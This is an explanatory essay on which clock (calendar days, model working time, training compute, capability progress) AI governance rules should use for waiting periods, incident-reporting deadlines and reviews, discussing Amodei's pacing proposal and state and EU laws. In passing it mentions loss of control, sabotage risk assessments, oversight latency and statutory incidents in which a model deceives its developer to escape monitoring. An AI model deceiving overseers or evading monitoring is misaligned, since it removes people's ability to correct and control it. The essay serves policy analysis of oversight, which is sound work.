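# Which clock to use for AI oversight, commitments and deadlines

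## Why the choice of clock matters

Laws, company policies and proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) set many time periods, such as how soon a developer must report an accident or how often it must repeat a risk assessment. These are usually measured in calendar days. But AI does not progress at a steady rate, so a 90-day rule covers twice as much progress when AI advances twice as fast.

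In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposed that companies be legally required to wait before using a new frontier model, one at the leading edge of capability, to improve later models. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the next generation of AI systems with less and less human work. Earlier that month, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. At that pace, a 90-day wait allows about as much improvement on those tasks as 180 days did previously.

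If the pace of change doubles, the effect on a 90-day rule depends on what the 90 days are for. If people need the time to run tests, they still get 90 days. But if a company must repeat its risk assessment every 90 days, each assessment has to last through twice as much change.

### Durations and triggers

For such rules, a clock is any quantity that only goes up and that people use to state how long something lasts or when it is due. Calendar time already fits this definition. But a company's next model may use less computation than its last, and an economy may shrink in a recession, so a clock based on computation or the size of the economy has to count the highest level so far.

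A rule can use a clock to set a duration, which is the difference between two readings, or a trigger, which is a single reading that starts or ends a duty. Anthropic's voluntary version of the waiting period uses both. In the wording quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the company will keep each new model that advances the frontier of capabilities out of research on improving future models "for the first 14 days after training". A gain in capability therefore triggers a wait of a fixed number of calendar days. The total wait also depends on how often it is triggered. Häggström, who finds the promise hopelessly weak, supposes that six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, and six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days.

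The event that starts a waiting period can matter as much as the number of days. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) treats the length of the wait before internal deployment and its starting point as separate choices. The wait can last for a number of calendar days or until the developer meets some condition. It can begin at the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), at the final one, or at one that closely resembles the version the company deploys. If it begins at the first checkpoint, most of the wait may pass before the finished model exists. Under annawang's preferred rule, the wait begins when the developer files a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) with an auditor. The minimum wait would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90.

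Some rules use a clock only to trigger duties, without setting how long those duties last. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, as Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds*. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants mandatory outside testing for models above a compute threshold.

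### Five clocks and what they have to time

Wall-clock time is ordinary calendar time: seconds, days, years.

Model time counts a model's own sequential steps of work, and people often convert it into the hours a person would need for the same work. It is also called subjective time, but that term refers to the work done and doesn't imply that the system experiences anything. A related idea is serial labour acceleration, which is how many times faster staff would have to do everything to match the value of AI help. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, imagines each Anthropic researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for every day outside.

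Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. It grows exponentially, so a duration on this clock is a ratio, such as "until the largest model has used four times as much". Heim and Koessler put the growth rate since 2010 at about fourfold a year, and at that rate this duration is about twelve months.

An economic doubling is the time it takes for the output of the world, or of a stated sector, to double. At 3% annual growth this takes about 23 years, and at 30% it takes less than three.

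The last candidate is capability progress, measured from test results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* uses several such measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it, and the time horizon is based on this finding. A convenient unit for this clock is the year of past-rate progress, which is the capability gain that took one calendar year in a stated earlier period.

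Effective compute sits between the last clock and training compute. It is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, so that equal amounts give roughly equal capability. A model trained with twice as much compute as another, using algorithms that need half as much for the same result, has four times the effective compute.

Many of these rules address the danger of loss of control, a state in which people can no longer stop or correct AI systems. This could happen suddenly or gradually. One possible route is automated AI research, though *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that observers disagree about it. Some expect automation to speed up capability gains and impair people's ability to understand and control AI, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing practice.

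If control could fail suddenly, the interval to measure is oversight latency, the time from the start of a harmful action until the overseers have detected, judged and stopped it.

A validity period is how long people may rely on a commitment or a safety case before someone must renew it. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting, and its author may want it to cover future systems too. Anthropic argued that its finding of very low sabotage risk also applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). How many days new models stay within such a scope depends on how fast they diverge from the old ones.

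Warning time is the interval between a recognisable sign of danger and the point at which acting on it no longer helps. It can start running before anyone agrees that the sign has appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, at least sixteen weeks of warning time had passed when the review came out on November 5.

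### Converting between clocks

The conversion rate between two clocks is how much of one passes per unit of the other. If clock B advances by *r* units for each unit of clock A, then

duration in B = duration in A × *r*

When *r* is 2 years of past-rate progress per calendar year, 90 calendar days equal 180 days of past-rate progress. As long as *r* stays constant, a deadline falls on the same date whichever unit the drafter uses.

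The rules part when *r* changes. Suppose a drafter works while *r* is 1, so that 90 calendar days and 90 days of past-rate progress look interchangeable, and suppose *r* jumps to 2 halfway through the period. The calendar rule runs its full length and lets through

45 × 1 + 45 × 2 = 135

days of past-rate progress. The progress rule still has 45 days to run at the jump, gets through them at double speed, and ends after 67.5 calendar days. Neither result is a mistake in the drafting. The calendar rule fixes the date and leaves the amount of progress uncertain, and the progress rule does the reverse. To choose a clock is to choose which of the two will absorb a wrong forecast.

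The same calendar period can also equal very different amounts of time on different clocks. Cotra estimates, with much uncertainty, that Anthropic would need to speed up labour perhaps tenfold to double the overall rate of progress, because progress depends on computing power as well as researchers' work. On those figures, 90 calendar days would contain 180 days of progress at the old rate and 900 days of staff work at the old speed. A deadline that runs "at AI speed" could use either measure.

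The conversion rate also doesn't give the delay that a waiting period causes, because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, and finds that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's own projections for a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The two analyses roughly agree, but this is weak confirmation because both draw on the same group's modelling.

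Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next models, the first and largest stage of their training, by at least six weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's median estimate is that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The two judgements are compatible because Amodei is comparing six weeks with a competitor's lead, while Lifland is estimating how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive.

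### What a good clock must do

Heim and Koessler addressed the narrower question of which metric should identify the models that regulators examine, and most of their criteria apply to clocks in general. A good clock tracks the danger. Outsiders can observe it, the regulated party cannot easily manipulate it, and people can plan around it.

A clock tracks danger if each unit on it brings roughly the same change in risk. Tracking danger is harder than tracking capability, because risk also depends on how much protective work has been done. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted slower capability gains so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", and people and institutions do much of that prevention. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained of a "mismatch in timescale" because Congress can take several years to act. Even a perfect measure of capability would not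 show whether a legislature or a team of testers had had enough time.

Anyone can read a calendar, but the pace of progress inside an AI company is hard to measure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team took 11 weeks to assess it at Anthropic, which is longer than a 60-day wait. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The resulting estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3. With a speed-up of 1.1, 90 calendar days contain 99 days of progress at the past rate, and with 2.9 they contain 261. A company and its regulator could therefore disagree in good faith, by months, about when a deadline falls.

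No company can change the calendar. It may be able to choose the day a calendar period starts, but annawang's filed hash would limit that choice. Training compute is hard to manipulate for a different reason. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally get a less capable model, so the evasion itself lowers the risk. Test results are easier to manipulate if the developer picks the tests or decides which model to submit.

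Planning for a deadline requires some advance notice of it. A date lets auditors hire staff and book computing time in advance. A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, which Heim and Koessler count among the main advantages of compute as a measure, but it can test a model's capabilities only once some version of the model exists.

These demands conflict. Heim and Koessler accept that capability evaluations and effective compute track risk more closely than raw compute does, but that both are much harder to measure. They would therefore use compute as a first filter and capability tests to decide which precautions a model needs.

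Much of the writing about units of AI progress uses them to forecast or describe, not to set deadlines. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defined a threefold acceleration as a past year's progress every four months, measured in effective compute, to give forecasters a clear question. The definition relied on the judgement of a hypothetical panel of experts to compare models. That is adequate for a survey, but an inspector could not use it to enforce a deadline. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) counts improvements in AI research judgement per "year of progress at the 2025 pace" because its forecasting model requires a unit of that kind. Cotra's ten days per day is also a description. A forecaster's choice of unit is not evidence of a view on how lawmakers should write deadlines.

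## The case for calendar time

Lawmakers state almost every deadline for AI developers in calendar time. This is partly habit, because laws on other subjects do the same, but calendar deadlines also make sense because people have to do much of the work that regulators want done. After an accident, engineers have to find out what happened, and officials have to read their report and decide whether to act. Better models may help with parts of this, but officials who must answer for a decision still need days to reach it. An agency that needs a secure test facility also has to wait for contractors and equipment.

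In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Treebeard, the wise, ponderous tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. Two hobbits try to rouse Treebeard against an army that is cutting down his forest, but he takes a full day just to greet another tree. Amodei means this as a complaint, and worries that even the recent moves towards AI policy are at least a year behind the technology. But he grants that governments often have good reasons to be slow, because they hold grave powers and should seldom use them in haste. A right to a hearing does little good if nobody has time to prepare for it. If a political institution has to make the decision, the deadline has to give it enough time, however fast the technology is moving.

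New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives an idea of the pace. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. On March 27, 2026, Hochul signed amendments she had negotiated, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, about a year and a half after the legislature first passed it.

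Some of these delays could get shorter. Amodei notes that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and expects AI simulations to replace some of the slow experiments. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence they would accept, so that they can adopt such methods as soon as the methods work. A deadline that suits today's regulators may therefore become too generous, but only once regulators change how they work, which may be long after the models improve.

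Calendar time also makes penalties easy to calculate. Under the RAISE Act, a large developer that fails to file a required disclosure statement can owe $1,000 for each day it is late. The company and the state can count those days without an expert. If the fine grew with each unit of AI progress, a court would first have to decide how much progress there had been.

### Reporting deadlines in current law

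The most precise calendar rules concern accidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, and define a "critical safety incident" in the same words. The definition includes death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California law as enacted, and the New York State Senate publishes the amended RAISE Act. In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act sets deadlines for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

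| Rule | Type of incident | Latest report | Time runs from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | A finding that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief |
| RAISE Act | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of that risk |
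| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days | Awareness |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death | 10 days | Awareness |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness |

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it doesn't specify a number of days. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, including 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights.

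New York's ordinary deadline is a fifth as long as California's, and it may also start earlier. New York's period starts when a developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, while a developer in California might argue that it has not "discovered" an incident it only suspects. So a rule can set a deadline in hours and still leave room for dispute about when it starts. None of these periods includes the time before anyone noticed the incident.

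The pace of AI progress is not a strong objection to these deadlines. Staff need the time to establish the facts and write them down, which takes about as long whether models improve slowly or quickly. Both states also let a developer amend its report later, so the first version can be incomplete. Faster AI progress may be a reason to require reports sooner, because more harm could follow in the same 15 days, but a legislature can address that by setting a shorter deadline, as New York did.

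The codified California section, as published on the legal research site Counsel Stack, has the same 15-day and 24-hour deadlines as the 2025 law. California is still adding to its rules. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

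Both laws also set longer periods. Large developers must review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. California lets the developer specify another reasonable schedule for these summaries, while in New York the state office has to agree to it. New York also requires a disclosure statement about ownership and contacts, which a developer must renew every two years, or earlier if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

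The United States has a voluntary arrangement at the federal level. An executive order of June 2026 called for a framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026). Because 30 days is a maximum, government testers might get far fewer, and those who need three weeks can't rely on such a rule to get them.

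### Dates that lawmakers can move

A company can't make a calendar date arrive sooner, but a legislature can postpone it, as the EU has done with its AI Act. Under the version adopted in 2024, most of the rules for high-risk systems would have applied from August 2, 2026. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were late, so in November 2025 the European Commission proposed that the rules apply a set number of months after it had confirmed that standards and other support were ready. The latest possible start would be December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Parliament and the member states kept these two dates and dropped the readiness condition.

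That choice is some evidence for calendar time, because the lawmakers had the alternative of a start that depended on readiness. This would have fitted its purpose more closely, but companies could not have known the date until the Commission announced its finding. The postponement also has a drawback that its length in months doesn't show. It moved the main date by 16 months, and if AI now advances twice as fast as before, systems will change as much in that time as they used to in 32 months.

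New York also postponed the start date of its RAISE Act. The first version would have taken effect ninety days after it became law, in March 2026. The amendments changed the date to January 1, 2027, more than nine months later.

### What the 60 to 90 day wait would buy

Accident-report deadlines and start dates mostly give people time to do their own work. Amodei's proposed waiting period also uses calendar time to slow the technology down. It is one of five principles for federal legislation in his November essay, along with risk assessments whenever a company starts to train or internally deploy a new frontier model, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, and limits on models whose capabilities advance faster than their safety. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

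Amodei proposes the waiting period because recursive self-improvement is hard to define. In the passage that Häggström quotes, Amodei describes it as a broad spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models for mundane jobs like writing code to filter data. At the other, a model might build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and the successor might do the same. Amodei calls this "full RSI", thinks it may be possible in the near future, and believes that no company should do it. A law against it would need a cutoff somewhere between the two ends. The waiting period uses a date as the cutoff, and applies to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities".

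Amodei describes the wait as "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", in words that Gould and Bostock quote. Control rods slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Some simple arithmetic shows why a fixed number of days could act like one. Suppose that a company needs *T* days to build each generation of models, cannot start on the next until the new model is available to help, and must wait *W* days before using it. Each cycle then takes

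*T* + *W* days.

If *T* is 180 days and *W* is 60, the wait lengthens the cycle by a third, from 180 days to 240. If AI help later cuts *T* to 30 days, the same wait triples the cycle, from 30 days to 90. However small *T* becomes, the company can complete at most about six cycles a year with a 60-day wait, or about four with a 90-day wait.

The best argument for stating the wait in calendar days may be that the wait then takes up a larger share of each development cycle as AI gets faster. A wait defined as the progress that used to take 60 days would last only 30 calendar days once progress had doubled in speed, so it would shrink just when development sped up. Testers would also have half as long to examine a more capable model.

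The arithmetic exaggerates the effect because real companies don't stop between generations. This is why a 60-day wait causes a delay of only 126 days, about a third of a year, in Gould and Bostock's simulation. They compare this with Amodei's hope, in his September essay, that pacing might add "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrive. So a wait limits how quickly a new model can contribute to its successors, but it doesn't limit overall progress to the same extent.

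The wait also gives people time to test the model before it works on its successors. annawang, whose similar proposal came out earlier in November, expects that this time will need to increase because more capable models begin to show problems that short tests miss, such as those that arise when many copies work together, when a task takes a long time or when the model has a memory. During the wait, annawang would forbid all internal use except safety testing. The only exception would be for emergencies, when an auditor could release a named model early to deal with a specific incident, for instance if a harmful model were already causing damage and the new one could counter it.

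Other advocates want a much longer delay but also state it in calendar time. annawang quotes a suggestion from the AI Futures Project that, when companies use models to help with AI research, they should use only models trained at least nine months ago. That is three times the upper end of Amodei's initial range.

### Anthropic's 14-day trial and its pretraining delay

Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research, so safety and security work can use the new model from the start. Parekh reports that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. The wait may get longer over time, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times (2026), *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

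Anyone can count the 14 days, but only someone inside the company can see what the model is doing during them. Someone also has to decide whether the new model may work on projects such as a tool that makes experiments run more reliably, which might serve both safety research and capability research. annawang's ban on nearly all internal use would be easier to check, but it would delay more work that is harmless.

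Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Its purpose was to improve the model's safeguards and the company's security, and Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so pretraining won't start just because the date has arrived. The six-week minimum is useful because managers who only had to meet a condition might declare success after a few days.

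The six-week delay has already let Anthropic move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow, and find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Reassigning people takes weeks of calendar time. But Parekh notes that Anthropic's own models did much of the work of finding the security issues, so faster AI can make a week of delay more productive as well as more dangerous.

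Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay does little to slow capabilities, because the company's other research continues. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic continued it throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress. In Lifland's median projections, the full automation of AI research would then come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The pretraining delay is three times as long as one 14-day wait, but it happens only once, while the wait recurs with every new frontier model.

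### Six generations times 14 days

Häggström objects to the trial because six waits of 14 days add up to only 84 days. He calls the three assumptions behind this figure optimistic, meaning that he thinks they make the delay look longer than it would be. He assumes that Anthropic gets through six more generations before it can no longer stop its own AI, that no progress happens during the waits, and that the waits create no technological overhang (a stock of unused improvements that take effect together once a wait ends).

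The total time is proportional to the number of generations, so three generations take 42 days and twelve take 168. Häggström suspects that six is far too many, but he gives no evidence for a particular number, and nobody can know the number in advance.

The other two assumptions are too generous to Anthropic, since research continues during a wait. Gould and Bostock found that a 14-day wait causes a delay of 37 days, which is less than half of Häggström's figure and less than three full waits. His sum therefore overstates the delay, as he said it would, but his objection still holds with the lower figure.

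The calculation is unfavorable to Anthropic in one respect, because it uses a 14-day wait for all six generations. If the wait were 14 days for the first two generations and 30 days for the next four, the total would be 148 days. Anthropic has said the wait may grow, but it hasn't promised any such schedule.

Under the proposed law, the same method gives 360 days for six waits of 60 days, and 540 for six of 90. On Häggström's generous assumptions, the law could therefore provide roughly the lower half of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped for. This makes his arithmetic much more an objection to the number 14 than to waiting periods or calendar days. Häggström would welcome the longer waits, and criticises Amodei for refusing to adopt them unless competitors are bound to do the same. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally.

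The sum counts only the days that waiting adds to Anthropic's own progress. If a competitor that does not wait reaches the same capabilities earlier, the world gains less than 84 days, and perhaps none. Häggström could answer that Anthropic still has no excuse to build the dangerous system itself.

Häggström, Amodei and Lifland can read the calendar in the same way and still differ about how many days are enough, so their disagreement isn't really about the multiplication. Häggström compares 84 days with abandoning the project, and even 540 days would look small in that comparison. Amodei considers a stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small requires many years of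 slowdown and probably an international agreement.

### When the number of days stops being right

The general objection to calendar rules is that a fixed number of days covers more and more progress. This applies most strongly to renewals, such as the three-monthly risk summaries and the yearly framework reviews. It applies less to waiting periods, which are meant to take up calendar time, but it still matters because work with older models also speeds up, so more happens during each wait, and the new model may need longer tests.

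Defenders of calendar time can reply that a wait set in days need not stay fixed. Amodei's agency could lengthen it without a new statute, and developers would still know on any given day how long they had to wait. The agency would need some evidence of how fast AI was advancing, so measurements of acceleration would still influence its decision. But officials could weigh uncertain measurements and hear the company's side before announcing a whole number of days. A measurement error would not automatically move the deadline, as it would if the law stated the wait in units of progress.

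How well this works depends on who has the discretion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's September proposals were "subject to revision if-and-when they get in Anthropic's way". Karpf wrote before Anthropic announced its 14-day trial, but the objection applies to the trial too, since the company can shorten that wait as easily as lengthen it. Karpf also argues that outside supervision works in banking because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Giving the discretion to a public agency prevents companies from revising the rules to suit themselves, provided they do not capture the agency.

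When AI speeds up, discretion should usually be used to lengthen waiting periods and shorten the interval between risk assessments. Amodei's proposal provides for longer waiting periods. The state laws are less helpful with risk assessments, because both allow a schedule other than three months but neither requires a shorter one.

Review clauses are a slower remedy. From January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, which determine who has to comply. The mandate doesn't cover the 15 days or the three months. New York's clause is broader because the office that administers the RAISE Act must publish a yearly report with any recommended updates to the whole article, which would include its deadlines. The first report is due in January 2028. If the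 legislature acted on it at once, and the change took as long to come into force as the original act did, the new deadline would apply from the summer of 2029.

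## The case for the model's own working time

A calendar deadline guarantees people a number of days, but it doesn't limit how much an AI system can do in those days. California allows 15 days for an incident report, and someone on a normal schedule works about 11 of them. An agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) working a hundred times faster would do 1,100 days' work in those 11 days, which would take one employee more than four years.

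The main argument for using model time is that if an agent is doing something harmful, the damage depends partly on how much it gets done before anyone checks. Suppose a rule required a person to review an agent's actions after every 40 hours' worth of work, judged by how long a person would need. An agent that ran day and night at human speed would be reviewed every 40 hours, and one ten times as fast would be reviewed every four hours. Nobody would have to amend the rule as agents got faster, whereas a weekly review would let more and more unchecked work build up.

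### Researchers who run on faster computers

The idea that a fast mind needs its own clock is older than language models. Eliezer Yudkowsky began a 1996 essay by saying that computing speed doubles every two years, then every "two years of work", and then every "two subjective years" of work. Papworth (2005) reposted these opening lines in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*. The three statements agree as long as the researchers are people whose speed never changes, but they differ once the researchers are AI systems that run on the computers they design.

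The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes the next step. Once AI matches human researchers, the first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so their next two subjective years take only one calendar year, and the two after that take six months. The total is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Each doubling takes two years on the researchers' own clock, but the whole endless series fits within four calendar years. After ten doublings, less than a day and a half of that time remains for all the others. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. He notes that physical limits would stop it at some point.

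On the mailing list where Yudkowsky presented the argument, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that computer power is not the same as intelligence, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why it should double every two *subjective* years. Kitchen (1996), in another reply with the same title, pointed out that engineers already used computers to lay out and simulate new chips, and that there were many more engineers than before. The work done in each calendar year had therefore been growing, yet the doubling time had stayed at about two years. If so, each doubling took more work than the last, and researchers on faster computers would need more than two subjective years for the next one. Kitchen expected a curve like the existing one, perhaps with a shorter but still constant doubling time.

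Yudkowsky soon gave up the literal version. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998), he described it as an illustration of positive feedback, not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still maintained that the human record of progress stops being a guide once AI can influence the speed of progress. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asked how much development of the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998. He thought it would be far off to expect progress to fall back to its 1998 level.

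The argument combines two claims, and only the first matters for a clock. The first is that a worker who runs twice as fast finishes a given piece of work in half the calendar time, if nothing else holds the work up, which is nearly true by definition. The second is that each step of technological progress takes a fixed amount of work, and Kitchen's reply gives good reason to doubt it. Model time can therefore measure how much work has been done since the last check, but it is a poor guide to how much progress that work has produced.

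Hanson's *The Age of Em* imagines a society of "ems", or emulations, which are computer models of individual human brains. In an interview on The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he estimated that a typical em would run about a thousand times faster than a person, in an economy that doubled every month. The em would experience about 83 years in a month, which he rounds to a century, and would have to retire around the end of that month. A 15-day reporting deadline would give the em 41 years, so it could spend a whole career on the report while the human official waited two weeks.

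Ems can also run faster when given more processors, so the number of em days in a calendar day would depend on how much someone was willing to pay. This would make model time awkward for deadlines that bind several parties, since two ems with different budgets would reach "30 days" at different times.

### Speed, copies and experience

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished faster minds from more minds. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a "speed superintelligence" as one that does what a person can do, but faster. A "collective superintelligence" consists of many smaller minds and is good at jobs that can be split into parts. In the guide's example, someone who works at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once finish only a little sooner than one.

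Extra copies don't add to model time, because it counts only sequential steps. If a thousand copies of a model work in parallel for an hour, they do a thousand hours of labour in one hour of model time. Which number matters depends on the danger. The copies can check a thousand computer systems for weaknesses within the hour, but they can't speed up a plan in which each move depends on the result of the one before. According to the guide, companies and governments are also slow compared with the people in them, so extra copies may make an organisation bigger without making it faster.

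Published figures often mix the two. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation runs 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. Agent workdays are the total time that agents spend running, divided into eight-hour days. One agent per researcher running day and night would account for almost all of the 3.1, as would three agents per researcher running only during office hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) mentions that researchers often use several sessions at once, so at least some of the total comes from parallel work. The figure doesn't show how quickly any agent works, and Popular AI warns that it doesn't measure discoveries or productivity.

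Whether a system experiences its "subjective" time makes no difference for oversight. Chalmers proposes to measure intelligence by what a system does, and notes that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. Similarly, an agent that does four years' work in 15 days leaves its overseers with four years' work to check, even if it experiences nothing. Anyone who believes that a system has experiences may care how long it has to wait, but that would be a concern about its welfare.

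### Fifteen days in tokens

Language models write in tokens, which are short pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. This gives a simple way to estimate how much a model can write before a deadline. Fifteen days contain

15 × 86,400 = 1,296,000 seconds,

so a model that writes 100 tokens a second without a break produces about 130 million tokens.

To turn that into working days, someone has to assume a human pace, and the result depends heavily on the choice.

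| Assumed human pace | Tokens in an eight-hour day | Working days in 129.6 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Talking without a pause, 150 words a minute | 96,000 | 1,350 |
| Typing without a pause, 40 words a minute | 25,600 | about 5,060 |
| Finished writing, 2,000 words a day | about 2,670 | 48,600 |

At 250 working days a year, these come to about 5, 20 and 194 years. When the model is reasoning step by step, talking is probably the fairest comparison, because most of its output is closer to thinking aloud than to finished prose. Even so, a rule that gave a model "one working year" between reviews would mean little unless it also specified the pace.

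Some models write much more than 100 tokens a second. In a mid-2026 snapshot of *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*, the testing company Artificial Analysis listed the fastest model, Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second and HyperNova 60B at 436. At those speeds, Mercury 2 could write about 1.2 billion tokens in 15 days, and HyperNova 60B about 565 million. Neither was among the models that scored highest for intelligence.

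A model also takes a moment to start writing. In October 2026 the developer Kunal Ganglani timed three newer models for *Streaming TTFT Benchmark*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon took 290 milliseconds to produce its first token, and Claude Opus 5.5 took longer. For an agent that makes 100,000 separate requests in 15 days, waits of that length add up to about eight hours. That is only about 2% of the period, so for most purposes writing speed matters far more.

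### What a fourfold speed-up is worth

Serial labour acceleration measures how much AI help is worth, not how many tokens the AI writes. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview reported that the model had made staff about four times as productive, and in April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt used serial labour acceleration to interpret that claim. He objected in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that nobody outside the company could tell what the claim meant.

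A fourfold gain from AI could mean a fourfold serial labour acceleration, in which case Anthropic's AI tools would be worth as much to it as having all its staff work four times faster. It could mean that the tools were worth as much as having four times as many staff of the same quality, which is much less valuable because large teams have to divide and coordinate their work. It could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. This can be true even when the help is worth little, because people use AI for small jobs that they would otherwise have skipped.

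To see how a labour speed-up affects AI progress, Greenblatt uses a formula with two inputs:

speed of algorithmic progress = (serial labour acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Experiment compute is the computing power available for trying out ideas, measured here relative to what the company would have had anyway. If it doesn't change, a labour speed-up of 4 makes algorithms improve 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times faster. But Greenblatt attributes only about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms. The other third comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not enlarge. Overall progress is therefore

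2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times faster. Doubling it takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt considers labour weights from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and the answer changes a great deal across that range.

| Weight on labour | Overall progress if labour is 4 times faster | Labour speed-up that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times faster | 21 |
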